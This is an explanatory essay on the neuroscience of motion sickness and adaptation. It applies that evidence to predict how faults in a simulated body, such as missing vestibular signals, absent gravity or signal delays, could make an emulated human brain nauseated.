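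People born unable to feel pain would be a better test. Some of them lack a working form of Nav1.7, a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to fire, and can break a bone without feeling it. They seem to have ordinary balance, so there is no obvious reason they would be immune to motion sickness. But medical reports about them focus on their injuries and their missing sense of smell, and no well-known experiment has tested whether they get motion sick. If they became nauseated in a tilted, rotating chair, it would be strong evidence that nausea from sensory conflict does not require working pain nerves.

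### Where pain and malaise meet

Pain and nausea begin in different places, but their signals meet in the parabrachial nucleus. It receives input from the area postrema, the solitary tract and the vestibular nuclei, along with a great deal of information about pain. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* cites an estimate that in cats, about 6,000 neurons connect the spinal cord to the parabrachial nucleus, compared with about 1,500 in the spinothalamic tract, the better-known pain pathway to the thalamus.

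One group of parabrachial neurons produces CGRP (calcitonin gene-related peptide), a chemical messenger also involved in migraine. *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* reports that these neurons respond to electric shocks, pinches and painful heat, and to lithium chloride and bacterial toxins, which make animals ill. Many of them connect to the central amygdala. Their activity suppresses appetite and helps animals remember threats.

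Researchers therefore often describe the CGRP neurons as a general alarm, although some of the cells could respond mainly to pain and others mainly to illness.

Silencing neurons in the parabrachial nucleus affects both pain and malaise. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes an experiment in which inactivating the parabrachial neurons that connect to the amygdala relieved the extra pain that follows an injury but did not change the animals' normal responses to painful stimuli. In Wan and colleagues' experiments on motion sickness in mice, inhibiting excitatory neurons in the parabrachial nucleus weakened the flavour avoidance that a vestibular signal had caused.

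These two experiments may not have silenced the same cells. The results may also differ between the sexes. *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain* reports that CGRP neurons became more active for about three weeks after an inflammatory injury in male mice, but not in females.

Blocking CGRP differs from silencing the neurons that release it, because they also release other messengers such as glutamate. CGRP seems unnecessary for many of the responses these neurons control, but it may matter more for nausea. According to *Beyond symptom*, CGRP-blocking antibodies, which doctors use to prevent migraines, reduced nausea in rats when the parabrachial CGRP neurons were causing it. When people with migraine receive one of these antibodies through a drip, nausea improves faster than any other symptom, within half an hour.

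This is some of the best evidence that a single treatment could reduce both pain and nausea. But the patients' nausea was part of a migraine, so it may have improved because the migraine was ending. It would be useful to test the same antibodies in healthy people who are motion sick.

### What each kind of block would do

Pain and nausea share only some pathways, so a painkiller's likely effect on nausea depends on the level at which it blocks pain. Pain signals start in nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage, and travel through the spinal cord and brainstem to the cortex. Opioids act at several of these levels. The table covers nausea from sensory conflict, not from poisons or illness.

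| Level of the block | Effect on pain | Effect on nausea |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptor | Stops pain from the affected area (measured in people) | No change (inferred) |
| Spinal cord | Stops pain from below the block (measured in people) | Little change (inferred, with weak support from a survey) |
| Opioid receptor | Relieves pain (measured in people) | Little nausea at rest, but often nausea during head movement (measured in people); shorter retching during motion sickness (measured in cats) |
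| Parabrachial nucleus | Relieves the extra pain after an injury (measured in animals) | Less flavour avoidance (measured in mice); less felt nausea (inferred) |
| Cortex | Can make pain less distressing (measured in some patients after surgery) | Possibly less distressing (inferred from brain scans) |

The prediction about nociceptors is the safest of these inferences. Motion sickness begins with signals from healthy balance organs, and nociceptors play no known part in it, so numbing a person's skin or a tooth should not prevent seasickness.

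The survey of people with spinal cord injuries found no increase in motion sickness, but such injuries don't block all pain. Spinal anaesthesia can cause nausea by lowering blood pressure, which is unrelated to sensory conflict.

The evidence on the cortex comes from a few patients whose surgeons destroyed part of the cingulate cortex to treat severe, lasting pain. Some said afterward that they still felt the pain but it bothered them less. Since the cingulate cortex is also active during nausea, the same operation might make nausea less distressing.

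The simplest pain relief for an emulation would be to stop the simulated body from sending nociceptive signals. If the emulated brain worked like the original and could feel, this should remove pain from simulated injuries but leave nausea from sensory conflict almost unchanged. This prediction extrapolates from the finding that motion makes uninjured people sick. It also depends on the scan having kept the pathways for pain and balance as separate as they are in a living brain.

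A simulated opioid would be riskier. Remifentanil made volunteers sick from movements that had previously been harmless, so an accurate simulation of the drug could create a conflict in an emulation whose simulated body had matched its brain. The risk would depend on where the drug acts. The emulated brain would reproduce the problem if the drug works mainly in the vestibular nuclei or the cerebellum. If it works mainly in the inner ear, the problem would appear only if the designer also simulated its effects there. Keeping the simulated head still might prevent most of the nausea, as it did in the volunteers.

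An operator who wanted to reduce both pain and nausea with a single intervention might block the parabrachial nucleus. The animal evidence makes this plausible, but the mice may still have felt ill and failed to learn from it. In an emulation, the same block could remove the signs of distress while leaving some of the distress.

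## When nausea fades and when it persists

Most people who get seasick feel better within a few days, even though the ship moves just as much. One explanation is adaptation, in which the brain updates its internal model until it predicts the new pattern of signals. Another is that the brain still registers the conflict but reacts to it less.

In the observer model, adaptation changes C, the learned rule for predicting signals, so the conflict shrinks. A weaker response to the conflict reduces nausea without changing the conflict. The subjective vertical model includes neither change, so its predicted sickness stays at a plateau.

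The two explanations predict different outcomes when normal conditions return. A brain that merely reacts less should cope well, while one that has relearned should make errors in the opposite direction, because it now expects signals that no longer come.

### Relearning or a weaker response

James Reason and Ashton Graybiel tested this in the US Navy's slow rotation room, a windowless circular room 15 feet wide in Pensacola, Florida. As in a rotating chair, people have little trouble there until they tilt their heads.

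Reason and Graybiel (1969), in *Adaptation to Coriolis Accelerations*, had 24 young men tilt their heads and trunks while the room turned at 1 revolution per minute (rpm). Once 24 movements in a row had felt normal, the room sped up by 1 rpm, and so on up to 6 rpm. The room then stopped for half an hour before turning the other way. Sixteen of the men kept tilting their heads during the pause, while the other eight wore braces that held their heads and trunks still.

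All eight restrained men found the reversed rotation stronger than the original, and six became at least moderately ill. Their brains still expected 6 rpm in one direction, so even 1 rpm in the other was about 7 rpm away from the prediction. Of the 14 active men who compared the two rotations, ten found the reversed one weaker and four found no difference. Only two men in the active group became at least moderately ill. If the men's brains had simply turned down their response to the balance organs, the reversed rotation should have felt milder to everyone.

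The active men had already experienced the opposite errors during the pause, as they readjusted to a stationary room, which seems to have prepared them for the reversed rotation. These results are good evidence of relearning, though Reason and Graybiel allow that some general damping may have contributed.

Prism goggles that swap left and right provide further evidence. Gonshor and Melvill Jones (1976) had four people wear them for 2 to 27 days and tested, in the dark, the reflex that turns the eyes opposite to the head. After about a week, the reflex had fallen to roughly a quarter of its normal strength. In the person who wore the goggles longest, the eye movements then shifted until they had roughly reversed, as the goggles required. Damping could explain the weaker reflex but not the change of direction.

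The cause of the relearning is less clear. Held, Reason and Oman all assumed that lasting conflict drives it. Oman and Cullen treat this as an open question, partly because an influential theory holds that the cerebellum learns from errors in movement instead.

Sickness and clumsiness can also fade separately. Graybiel, in *Angular Velocities, Angular Accelerations, and Coriolis Accelerations*, describes four people who lived in the room for four or five days at a time while it turned at 4 rpm. Air bearings and fibreglass moulds let them lie horizontally and "walk" on the wall. When they stood up after their sickness had gone, they were unsteady on their feet, but the sickness didn't return. By contrast, the mice that Wan and colleagues spun daily stopped tumbling but still ate less on the tenth day. An emulation that moved well in its simulated body might therefore still feel sick.

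### Why gradual change helps

In one of Graybiel's experiments, four people spent 12 days in a room rotating at 10 rpm, or 60 degrees a second. They had severe symptoms, especially in the first half, but few or none when the room stopped. Graybiel and his colleagues then looked for a gentler way to reach the same speed.

| Route to 10 rpm | Result |
|---|---|
| Three steps over about three days, tried twice | Did not prevent sickness |
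| 40 small steps over 40 hours | Did not prevent sickness |
| Nine steps over 16 days | No obvious symptoms, except probably drowsiness |
| Steps over about two days, with hundreds of timed head movements at most speeds | One of six people became clearly ill; the others had mild symptoms or none before the room stopped |
| Ten steps in one session, each taken once the movements felt normal | Four of ten men had to stop early |

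The 16-day figure comes from Graybiel and Wood's *Rapid Vestibular Adaptation in a Rotating Environment by Means of Controlled Head* (1968). They also ran the two-day experiments. Graybiel's later chapter gives 25 days for the nine-step schedule, perhaps because that figure includes time spent at full speed.

Small steps presumably help because each adds only a little conflict, which the brain can learn to predict before the next one. But small steps were not enough on their own, since the 40-hour schedule had the most steps and still failed. People also need to practice the head movements that make them sick. Graybiel reports that those who avoid these movements don't adapt.

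People need very different amounts of practice to adapt. Reason and Graybiel (1969), in *Progressive Adaptation to Coriolis Accelerations Associated with 1-RPM Increments in the Velocity*, counted head movements in sequences of eight. Among the six men who adapted to 10 rpm, the total ranged from 9 sequences to 390, excluding the final check at each speed. The median was 8 sequences to get through 4 rpm and 38.5 to get through 10 rpm, so later steps took more practice even though every step was 1 rpm.

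Part of what people learn in the rotating room applies only to one direction of rotation, and it fades over several hours even if they keep their heads still. Another part is more general and lasts longer. Three people who completed a three-day schedule did better in follow-up tests over the next seven weeks than before the schedule, although the tests gave them more practice. Graybiel also describes ten people who adapted to 7 or 10 rpm before making head movements in weightless flight. All ten benefited, including one who had previously got sick in weightlessness even without rotating.

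An operator could apply the same approach to an emulation by starting with a simulated body close to the original and changing it in small steps. This assumes the emulated brain can still learn. Otherwise, gradual change would only delay the full conflict. A fixed timetable would be risky because, judging by the human data, some emulations would probably need far more practice than others.

### Space sickness and reversing goggles

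Weightlessness changes the otolith signals abruptly, and astronauts can't approach it in small steps. *Cleared for Launch*, a medical review, reports that 60–80% of crew members get space motion sickness within their first 72 hours, and that it typically resolves over 48 to 72 hours. Medication may shorten or mask some cases, so these figures don't show exactly how fast the brain adapts.

In *Vestibular adaptation to an altered gravitational environment*, Nooij notes that people can have the same symptoms on Earth after a long spell at high gravity in a centrifuge. She concludes that the symptoms are caused by the need to adapt to a different level of gravity, rather than by weightlessness itself.

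If so, returning to Earth should cause sickness again, and it often does. In *Effects of short-duration spaceflight on the execution of critical mission tasks*, four people from the long-duration group (11.1%) could not complete some or all of the standing and walking tests shortly after landing. The reasons included motion sickness, trouble standing upright because of low blood pressure, and mission constraints, so it is unclear how many were too nauseated to finish.

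*Back to the future* reports that the Skylab astronauts, by contrast, got less sick from head movements in a rotating chair after the mission than before it, and that this lasted for several weeks. Relearning for weightlessness does not obviously explain the improvement. Practice may have helped, since the astronauts had repeated the test in orbit, or their brains may have become less responsive to this kind of conflict.

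Better predictions can reduce nausea even before the brain has adapted. In *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings using anticipatory cues*, volunteers spent an hour at double gravity, then up to an hour in a seat that moved like a boat. Some wore a headset that showed their current motion and their motion one second ahead. They developed fewer stomach symptoms than those without it, although overall sickness scores did not differ significantly.

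*A Case Study of Severe Space Motion Sickness* (Reschke, Wood and Clément, 2018) describes an astronaut who was severely ill for several days in orbit and also got sick while wearing prisms that reversed vision. This person may have been unusually sensitive to changes in how the senses relate to movement, though one case can't establish a general link between the two kinds of sickness.

People can get used to such changes in vision. For eight days in the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down. He described something like mild seasickness at first, which passed as he learned to move around. Bock and Oman's volunteers kept getting sicker in their reversing goggles, perhaps because several minutes was too little time to adapt.

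The experience of returning astronauts suggests that correcting a fault could also make an emulation sick. If its brain had adapted to simulated gravity at half the normal strength, suddenly restoring normal gravity would create a new conflict. This assumes that the emulation had adapted by relearning its internal model rather than by becoming less responsive.

### Repeated and prolonged virtual reality

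Cybersickness usually decreases when people repeat the same experience. Hill and Howarth (2000) exposed people to the same virtual environment on five consecutive days and found that their symptoms declined. Howarth and Hodder (2008) extended this to ten sessions, varied the gap between them from one day to a week, and found that the improvement depended mainly on the number of sessions, not on the spacing.

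The benefit therefore seems to survive a gap of up to a week, whereas the direction-specific learning in the rotating room faded within hours. Perhaps people learn to treat the headset as a separate situation with its own rules, much as someone can learn to ride a bicycle without forgetting how to walk. They may also learn to move their heads less or to look away from the most sickening motion, which would reduce symptoms without changing the internal model.

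It is unclear how well the benefit of practice transfers to new content. Palmisano and Constable (2022) found that reductions in sickness appeared to be specific to the game people had practised. Adhanom and colleagues (2022) reported that people who practised with gradually increasing visual motion in an abstract scene were also less sick in a realistic one. Practice may transfer when two experiences share the same kind of conflict, such as a gliding view with no acceleration, but neither study shows that this holds generally.

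Repeated exposure can also make people more sensitive, though few controlled experiments have tested this. People who get very sick may drop out of a study before its later sessions, which would make the average improvement look larger than it is.

Much longer sessions have given mixed results. In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (2022), Biener and colleagues compared a working week in a headset with one at an ordinary desk. Among the 16 people whose results they report, sickness in the headset was in the worst category on the usual scale and decreased only slightly over the week. Two people dropped out on the first day because of migraine, nausea and anxiety.

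This looks much less encouraging than the repeated-session studies, but the two kinds of study measured different problems. Office work involves little virtual movement, so eye strain, tiredness and the weight of the headset probably contributed more to the scores than sensory conflict did. Updating the brain's internal model does not relieve discomfort from the headset's weight. Nordahl and colleagues (2019) had two people spend 12 hours in virtual reality. Their symptoms were generally mild and peaked after about seven hours, which does not suggest that nausea must keep increasing.

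The brain might also adjust through sensory reweighting, in which it changes how much it relies on each sense. Izadi Sokhtabandani (2026) studied this in *Recalibrating Reality*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Waterloo. In the observer model, reweighting changes K, the strength with which each sense corrects the estimate of motion, whereas relearning changes C.

In the first experiment, intense virtual reality shifted people's sense of upright toward the direction of gravity and away from the line of their bodies. Those with larger shifts reported less sickness. In the second experiment, which used a different test, there was no consistent shift across the group, but people who came to rely more on vision tended to be sicker.

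In the third experiment, Izadi Sokhtabandani tried to change the weights directly by applying random electrical stimulation to the balance system, expecting the brain to rely on that system less. Instead, the stimulation made people sicker and caused more of them to drop out. Izadi Sokhtabandani interprets cybersickness as a failure to reweight unreliable senses, but the first two experiments can't show which came first, since feeling sick might interfere with reweighting. In the third, the estimates of the weights were unstable, so it isn't clear that the stimulation changed them as intended. Based on this result, adding noise to a simulated body's vestibular signals would be a poor way to make a brain ignore them.

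### Errors that cannot be learned

Relearning requires a consistent relation between movement and the senses. Richard Held and Sanford Freedman (1963) distinguished rearrangement, in which this relation is new but consistent, from disarrangement, in which it keeps changing unpredictably.

Experiments with prisms illustrate the difference. If a prism shifts a person's view of their hand to the right by a fixed amount, they reach to the wrong place but soon correct the error. When they take off the prism, they miss in the opposite direction. But if the prism's strength keeps changing independently of the hand's movements, no single correction works. People who moved their hands while looking through such a prism were less accurate afterward, missing on both sides of the target.

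Rearrangement gives the brain a new C to learn in the observer equation, but disarrangement leaves no stable C. But an error can change and still follow a rule that a brain could in principle learn. For example, a simulated arm might lag more when it moves faster, but always by the same amount at a given speed.

People can learn to move with a constant delay. Cunningham, Billock and Tsou (2001) had volunteers steer around obstacles while the picture lagged by about a fifth of a second. They improved with practice, then did worse when the researchers removed the delay, as expected if they had relearned the timing.

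The evidence on nausea is weaker. The random delays in Stauffert and colleagues' experiment also increased the average lag, so unpredictability may not have been the only reason people got sicker. In the experiment with lags that rose and fell every one or five seconds, both patterns were regular, so the brain could have learned either. Neither experiment tested whether people got used to the lag over repeated sessions. A proper test would compare a group given a constant lag with a group given a random lag, keep the average mismatch the same, and check whether only the first group recovered.

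Seasickness suggests that the rule may not apply to nausea as well as it does to movement. Most people recover even though they can't predict exactly when the next wave will hit. They may learn the predictable parts of the ship's motion, such as how it rolls back after each wave, and how to keep their balance as it does. Their brains may also react less to whatever conflict remains.

An emulation whose simulated body had random faults would probably stay clumsy, assuming it learned as people do. Its nausea is harder to predict. Random errors would prevent it from removing the sensory conflict completely, but the nausea could still ease somewhat if the emulation responded less strongly to that conflict.

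### When symptoms last

By a commonly quoted estimate, about one person in twenty never gets used to the sea. Robert Schwab described such cases among US Navy sailors in 1943 and called the condition "chronic seasickness". Nausea and vomiting can return on every rough voyage, and some sailors have to take jobs ashore. The estimate is imprecise because people who suffer badly tend to leave the sea before anyone can find out whether they would have recovered.

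Similarly, one of the ten men in the single-session rotating-room experiment made 1,800 head movements at 5 rpm without any sign of adaptation, then had to stop because of persistent stomach discomfort. Because the rotation was steady, his case shows that some people don't adapt quickly even to a consistent sensory change. He might have adapted over several days.

Losing one balance organ causes a different kind of lasting conflict, because the damaged side stops signalling and the brain interprets the imbalance as a strong turn. The person usually has severe vertigo, nausea and vomiting. These symptoms generally ease within days as the vestibular nuclei rebalance activity between the two sides, even if the nerve never recovers.

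Recovery is often incomplete because the brain can correct a constant imbalance but can't recreate all the missing information. During a fast turn toward the damaged side, the remaining organ can't reduce its firing below zero, so it signals the movement poorly. People may still have blurred vision, dizziness or unsteadiness during such movements, but constant nausea is less typical. An emulation might follow the same course after one simulated ear stopped working, if the model included the changes in firing that restore the balance.

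Many people feel the ground rock for a few hours after a voyage. In mal de débarquement syndrome ("sickness of disembarkation"), the rocking, bobbing or swaying lasts for more than two days and sometimes for years. It usually eases when the person rides in a car or boat again. The brain may have learned to predict the ship's rhythm and failed to unlearn it, which would explain this relief, but nobody has established the mechanism. The main complaints are the false motion, fatigue and difficulty concentrating, and many people with the syndrome have little nausea.

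Mingjia Dai, Bernard Cohen and colleagues (2014) tried to treat the syndrome by retraining the balance system. They rolled patients' heads from side to side at the rhythm of the rocking each patient felt, while the patients watched moving stripes. Of 24 patients, 17 (about 70%) recovered completely or substantially. The study had no control group, so expectation or natural recovery could explain some of the improvement.

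Sopite syndrome is drowsiness, apathy and a loss of interest in work or company, caused by motion. Graybiel and James Knepton named it in 1976 and noted that it can be the only sign of motion sickness. In Graybiel and Wood's first experiment, one volunteer grew sleepy at 2 rpm but had no stomach discomfort until 5 rpm. The nine-step schedule prevented other symptoms but probably not drowsiness. Gradual exposure may therefore prevent nausea but not every effect of sensory conflict.

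| Condition | Main lasting complaint | Does nausea persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic seasickness | Nausea and vomiting | Yes, during continued or repeated exposure |
| Loss of one balance organ | Dizziness and unsteadiness during fast head movements | Usually fades within days |
| Mal de débarquement syndrome | A feeling of rocking or swaying, with fatigue | Sometimes, but it is not the main complaint |
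| Sopite syndrome | Drowsiness and apathy | Not necessarily |

Chronic seasickness is the best human evidence that nausea could persist in an emulation whose sensory conflict never stopped. The other conditions suggest that an emulation could recover from nausea and still feel dizzy, tired or as if it were moving. Sopite syndrome would be easy to overlook, because an apathetic emulation might stop complaining and appear to have adapted to its simulated body.

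## How an emulated brain could receive conflicting signals

No existing simulated brain could get seasick. The brains that researchers have connected to simulated bodies come from worms and flies, which have no vestibular nuclei or area postrema, and nobody has reconstructed a whole mammalian brain. But the worm and fly projects show how software feeds a body's signals into a brain, and some of their problems would also matter for a human emulation.

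### Simulated brains with simulated bodies

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, a simulation of the worm in which sensory neurons respond to a virtual environment and motor neurons move a virtual body. Each movement changes what the sensory neurons detect next. Earlier worm projects mostly lacked this closed loop. BAAIWorm includes 136 of the neurons, enough to model sensing and crawling but not the whole nervous system.

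Fruit fly models are much larger. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives a more cautious description. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons, with wiring based on electron microscope images. It receives taste, smell, touch and visual signals, though the company calls the visual signals somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect behaviour. A few of the model's output neurons steer separate software trained to walk by imitating real flies.

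In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and did not train the network to walk or navigate. The network's 172,433 neurons received only smells and the sight of approaching objects, yet the fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. It reached 18% after the researchers shuffled the connections, and 2% when they replayed its leg commands with the senses off. Both the wiring and the sensory feedback mattered, although a hand-written rule turned the motor neurons' firing into steps.

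Only one of these flies, a home-built one, has a sense of balance. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes its simulated nervous system of 166,700 neurons, which drives a small walking machine. The machine's gyroscope stimulates the neurons of the halteres, the beating organs that flies use to sense rotation. No journal has reviewed the project. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) warns that most of the popular fly-brain demonstrations whose code he could find do not complete the loop from sensation to movement.

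Simulated rodents have better balance signals, but artificial networks control them, not reconstructed brains. The rat in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) receives signals for which way is up and for its body's acceleration and rotation. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) improved that body, modelled its controller on known spinal cord circuits, and trained it to walk. One part of the controller is called the "brainstem", but it is a single equation that converts a target speed into a command.

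| Model | What controls the body | Senses | Balance signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 worm neurons | Input from a virtual environment | None described |
| Eon Systems | About 140,000 fly neurons and trained walking software | Taste, smell, touch, some vision | None described |
| Minnick and colleagues | 172,433 fly neurons and a fixed walking rule | Smell, approaching objects | None |
| *Fly Rig Anatomy* | 166,700 fly neurons | Camera, leg position | Rotation |
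| *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* | Trained network | Camera, touch, joint position | Upright direction, acceleration, rotation |
| Bhattasali and colleagues | Trained network based on spinal circuits | Camera, touch, joint position | Head tilt, acceleration, rotation |

Some models fall between the two groups. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the layout of a network and trains it to walk. *The digital sphinx*, by Tuthill and three co-authors (2026), showed that training makes such results hard to interpret. It connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model works like the animal. If a simulated rat stopped moving when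 its balance signals failed, that would not show that it felt ill.

Simulated mammals with reconstructed brains are still only planned. In *Mus siliconus*, Oota, Yokota and Mori (2026) propose a simulated mouse with muscles, touch and proprioception, but it would model neurons with simplified equations instead of using a scanned brain.

### What a matching body would have to supply

Unlike a headset user, an emulation has no real body whose signals could conflict with those from the simulated one. One physics program can calculate how the simulated head moves and derive every sensory signal from that motion, so those from the eyes, ears and neck can match exactly.

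Sensory conflict also depends on what the brain has learned to expect, so it can occur even when the senses agree with each other. The simulated rats' sensors report the speed of a turn directly, as a gyroscope does. A network can learn to use that signal during training, but a human brain is used to inner-ear canals whose signal fades during a steady turn. Suppose the signal fades with a time constant of 5 seconds and an emulated person spins in a chair at 60 degrees a second. After 10 seconds, real canals would signal about 8 degrees a second, and when the chair stopped they would signal a turn of about 52 degrees a second the other way. A perfect gyroscope would signal 60 and then zero, which differs from what the brain expects by about 52 degrees a second both times.

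The rats' sensors also report tilt and acceleration separately, which real otoliths can't do. To match a human brain, the software would have to:

1. calculate the rotation and acceleration of the simulated head
2. make the rotation signal fade as it does in real canals
3. combine gravity and acceleration into a single force on the otoliths
4. convert the results into a firing rate for every nerve fibre, including its resting rate.

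The last step is probably the hardest to get right. Eon Systems acknowledges that it chose somewhat arbitrarily how strongly each stimulus activates a sensory neuron. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) notes that simulated bodies often lack detailed sensory organs.

Six faults seem especially likely. The predictions for them assume that the emulation can feel. They also assume that its brain works like the original, except where the fault is in the scan.

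### No signal from either ear

The simplest mistake is to leave out the balance organs, as most of the fly models do. If both vestibular nerves are silent, their signals are equal, so the emulated brain should not register a turn while the head is still. But when the emulation turns its head at 100 degrees a second, its brain predicts a matching signal from the semicircular canals and receives nothing. The reflex that steadies the eyes would also fail, and the view would blur.

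The nearest biological case is a person who has lost the function of both inner ears. Such people rarely get motion sick, but those in the best-known experiments had lost it long before. Some antibiotics can destroy both inner ears within weeks, and people poisoned this way usually complain more of unsteadiness and jumping vision than of spinning or nausea. An emulation would therefore probably feel little nausea, though it might feel some at first.

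It is less clear what would happen if the emulation couldn't learn. People without balance function may resist motion sickness because nothing drives their vestibular nuclei, or because their brains have learned not to expect the missing signals. An emulation that couldn't learn would have only the first protection. Musk shrews and squirrel monkeys also became resistant after losing balance function, which slightly favours the first explanation, but those animals could still learn, so they too may have stopped expecting the signals.

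A designer might instead hold both nerves at their normal resting rates. That could well be worse, because the emulation would get a false signal of stillness whenever it moved, much as a seated headset user does.

### Unequal resting rates

Suppose the software makes the right vestibular nerve fire at 90 impulses a second and the left at 60 while the head is still. Suppose also that each degree per second of turning to the right raises the right nerve's rate by 0.5 and lowers the left's by 0.5, which is a round figure but in line with recordings from monkeys. The difference between the two nerves then changes by 1 impulse a second for each degree per second, so the brain would register a turn to the right at

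(90 − 60) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 30 degrees a second.

If the left nerve were silent, the false turn would be 90 degrees a second.

Much smaller errors could matter. One type of monkey canal fibre has an average resting rate of 111 impulses a second, and the other type has a rate of 96. If a designer gave every fibre on one side the first rate and every fibre on the other side the second, the emulated brain would receive a false signal of turning at 15 degrees a second. People can usually detect a turn of one or two degrees a second in the dark, so the resting rates on the two sides might have to match to within about 2%.

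A constant imbalance also doesn't match a steady turn, because the signal from real canals fades during a steady turn. Only a turn that keeps getting faster can hold the signal constant. With a time constant of 5 seconds, a signal stuck at 30 degrees a second implies a turn that speeds up by 30/5 = 6 degrees a second every second. After a minute, the implied turn would reach one rotation a second, but the emulated person's eyes and otoliths would not detect it.

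A large imbalance between the signals from the two emulated inner ears would very likely cause nausea, since the closest biological cases are suddenly losing one inner ear and having a vestibular implant switched on. As in patients, the nausea should fade within hours or days if the vestibular nuclei can rebalance their activity. If the software kept all connections fixed, the false sense of turning would last as long as the fault.

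Leaving out resting activity throughout a brain causes other errors. Minnick and colleagues first ran their fly network with no background firing. Activating a neuron that steers the fly then increased the drive to the legs on the neuron's side. With a background of 2 impulses a second, the same neuron reduced that drive, as it appears to do in real flies. An inhibitory signal can't lower the activity of a cell that is already silent, and a vestibular system relies heavily on inhibition to compare its two sides.

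### No gravity at the otoliths

A physics program may output the head's acceleration but leave out gravity. The otoliths of a simulated body standing on a floor would then signal zero force, which real otoliths do only in free fall.

If the brain kept assuming normal gravity, it could only explain the missing force as a fall with an acceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared. After ten seconds, it would estimate that the emulated person had fallen 490 metres, even though the floor was still under their feet. The brain might instead conclude that gravity had disappeared. In the subjective vertical model, sensed gravity follows the otolith signal with a time constant of up to 5 seconds. At that upper limit, it would drop from 9.81 to 3.6 metres per second squared after 5 seconds and to 0.5 after 15.

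By that calculation, the conflict should be nearly over within a minute, but astronauts in weightlessness stay sick for two or three days. They presumably also have a learned expectation of what should happen when they move, which adapts more slowly. On Earth, tilting the head forward 30 degrees from upright changes the pull along its front-to-back axis by 9.81 × sin 30° = 4.9 metres per second squared. In orbit, and in the faulty simulated body, the change is zero.

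Most astronauts get sick in weightlessness, so an emulation with this fault probably would too, mainly when it moved its head. The comparison is imperfect because an astronaut's legs and skin also stop signalling weight, whereas the emulation would still feel its feet pressing on the floor. That contradiction might make the sickness worse, or the pressure might help the brain work out which way is down. The emulation should recover within days if it can still learn, but if its learning is frozen, each tilt of the head would violate the same expectation indefinitely.

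If the strength of simulated gravity kept changing at random, the brain would have no stable value to learn. A milder, constant error, such as gravity fixed at 9 m/s² instead of 9.81 m/s², would be much easier to adapt to.

### Late signals

An emulated brain can run faster or slower than real time. If it runs at *k* times normal speed, a delay of *L* in the outside world lasts *kL* in the brain's own time. At ten times normal speed, a communication delay of 20 milliseconds lasts 200 milliseconds for the brain.

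If the delay affects only vision, the closest comparison is lag in a headset. When an emulated head turns at 100 degrees a second, a 200-millisecond delay would put the view 20 degrees out of place, compared with 2 degrees for a 20-millisecond delay. In Palmisano and colleagues' experiments, people got sicker as lag increased up to about 200 milliseconds, so this emulation would probably become nauseated whenever it looked around. If every sense were delayed equally, the senses would agree with each other but not with the brain's predictions, which the observer model implies is also a conflict. No experiment has tested this directly, because nobody can delay the signals from a person's inner ears.

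The body's speed matters more than the delay. Suppose the brain runs ten times too fast while its body is a robot in the ordinary world. Removing the 20-millisecond delay would help very little, because a head turn that should take half a second would still last five seconds in the brain's time. A dropped cup would take ten times as long to land, as if gravity were a hundred times weaker, although the otoliths would still signal normal gravity.

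Running the brain and body on a shared simulated clock avoids the mismatch. Eon's software calculates 15 milliseconds of the fly's brain activity, then 15 milliseconds of its body's movement, and repeats. The two stay synchronised however slowly the computer runs, and the fly's brain could not detect the pauses. Exchanging signals between them still adds a delay of up to 15 milliseconds, which Eon says may be too long for some behaviours.

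A robot can't pause when its brain does, because the world around it keeps moving. The home-built fly's brain runs at 0.23 times real time on one type of processor and 1.46 times on another. If signals from its motion sensors arrived 50 milliseconds late, the delay would last about 12 milliseconds in the brain's time on the first processor and 73 on the second. Moving an emulation to a faster computer could therefore change how well its body's timing matched its brain's.

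People can learn to move with a constant delay, so an emulation with intact learning probably could too. It is less certain that its nausea would fade at the same pace. If the computer's workload made the delay vary unpredictably, the emulation could adapt to the average delay but not to the variation.

### Errors in the scanned brain

A conflict can also arise when every signal from the simulated body is correct, because an error in the scanned circuits that predict those signals has the same effect as an error in the signals.

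In the recordings from monkeys, the likely conflict neurons in the vestibular nuclei respond about 70% less to the monkey's own head turns than to turns imposed from outside. As a rough calculation, suppose a scan preserved these neurons but halved the strength of the signal that cancels the predicted part. They would then respond to voluntary head turns at 65% of full strength instead of 30%, more than doubling the usual conflict signal. If an error in the scan turned inhibition into excitation somewhere along the pathway, the prediction could add to the signal instead of cancelling it. The response would then rise to 170%, and a voluntary head turn would register as a strong push from outside.

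Mistakes of this type already occur. In the fly network that Minnick and colleagues built, two cells that normally inhibit the region for odour memory excite it instead, because the software that identifies chemical messengers from images assigned them the wrong one. With the wiring as scanned, an odour activated 68% of the main cells in that region, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. The wrong messenger was only a small part of the problem, and the researchers brought activity into the normal range by cutting the output of another class of neuron to 15% of the value its connections implied.

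The wiring also left out an electrical connection between the fly's main escape neuron and a neuron that makes it jump. The signal did not get through until the researchers added the connection by hand. Electrical connections are common in the inferior olive, a part of the mammalian brainstem that helps the cerebellum learn from errors. A scan that missed them might therefore give the emulated brain a faulty internal model and impair its ability to correct that model.

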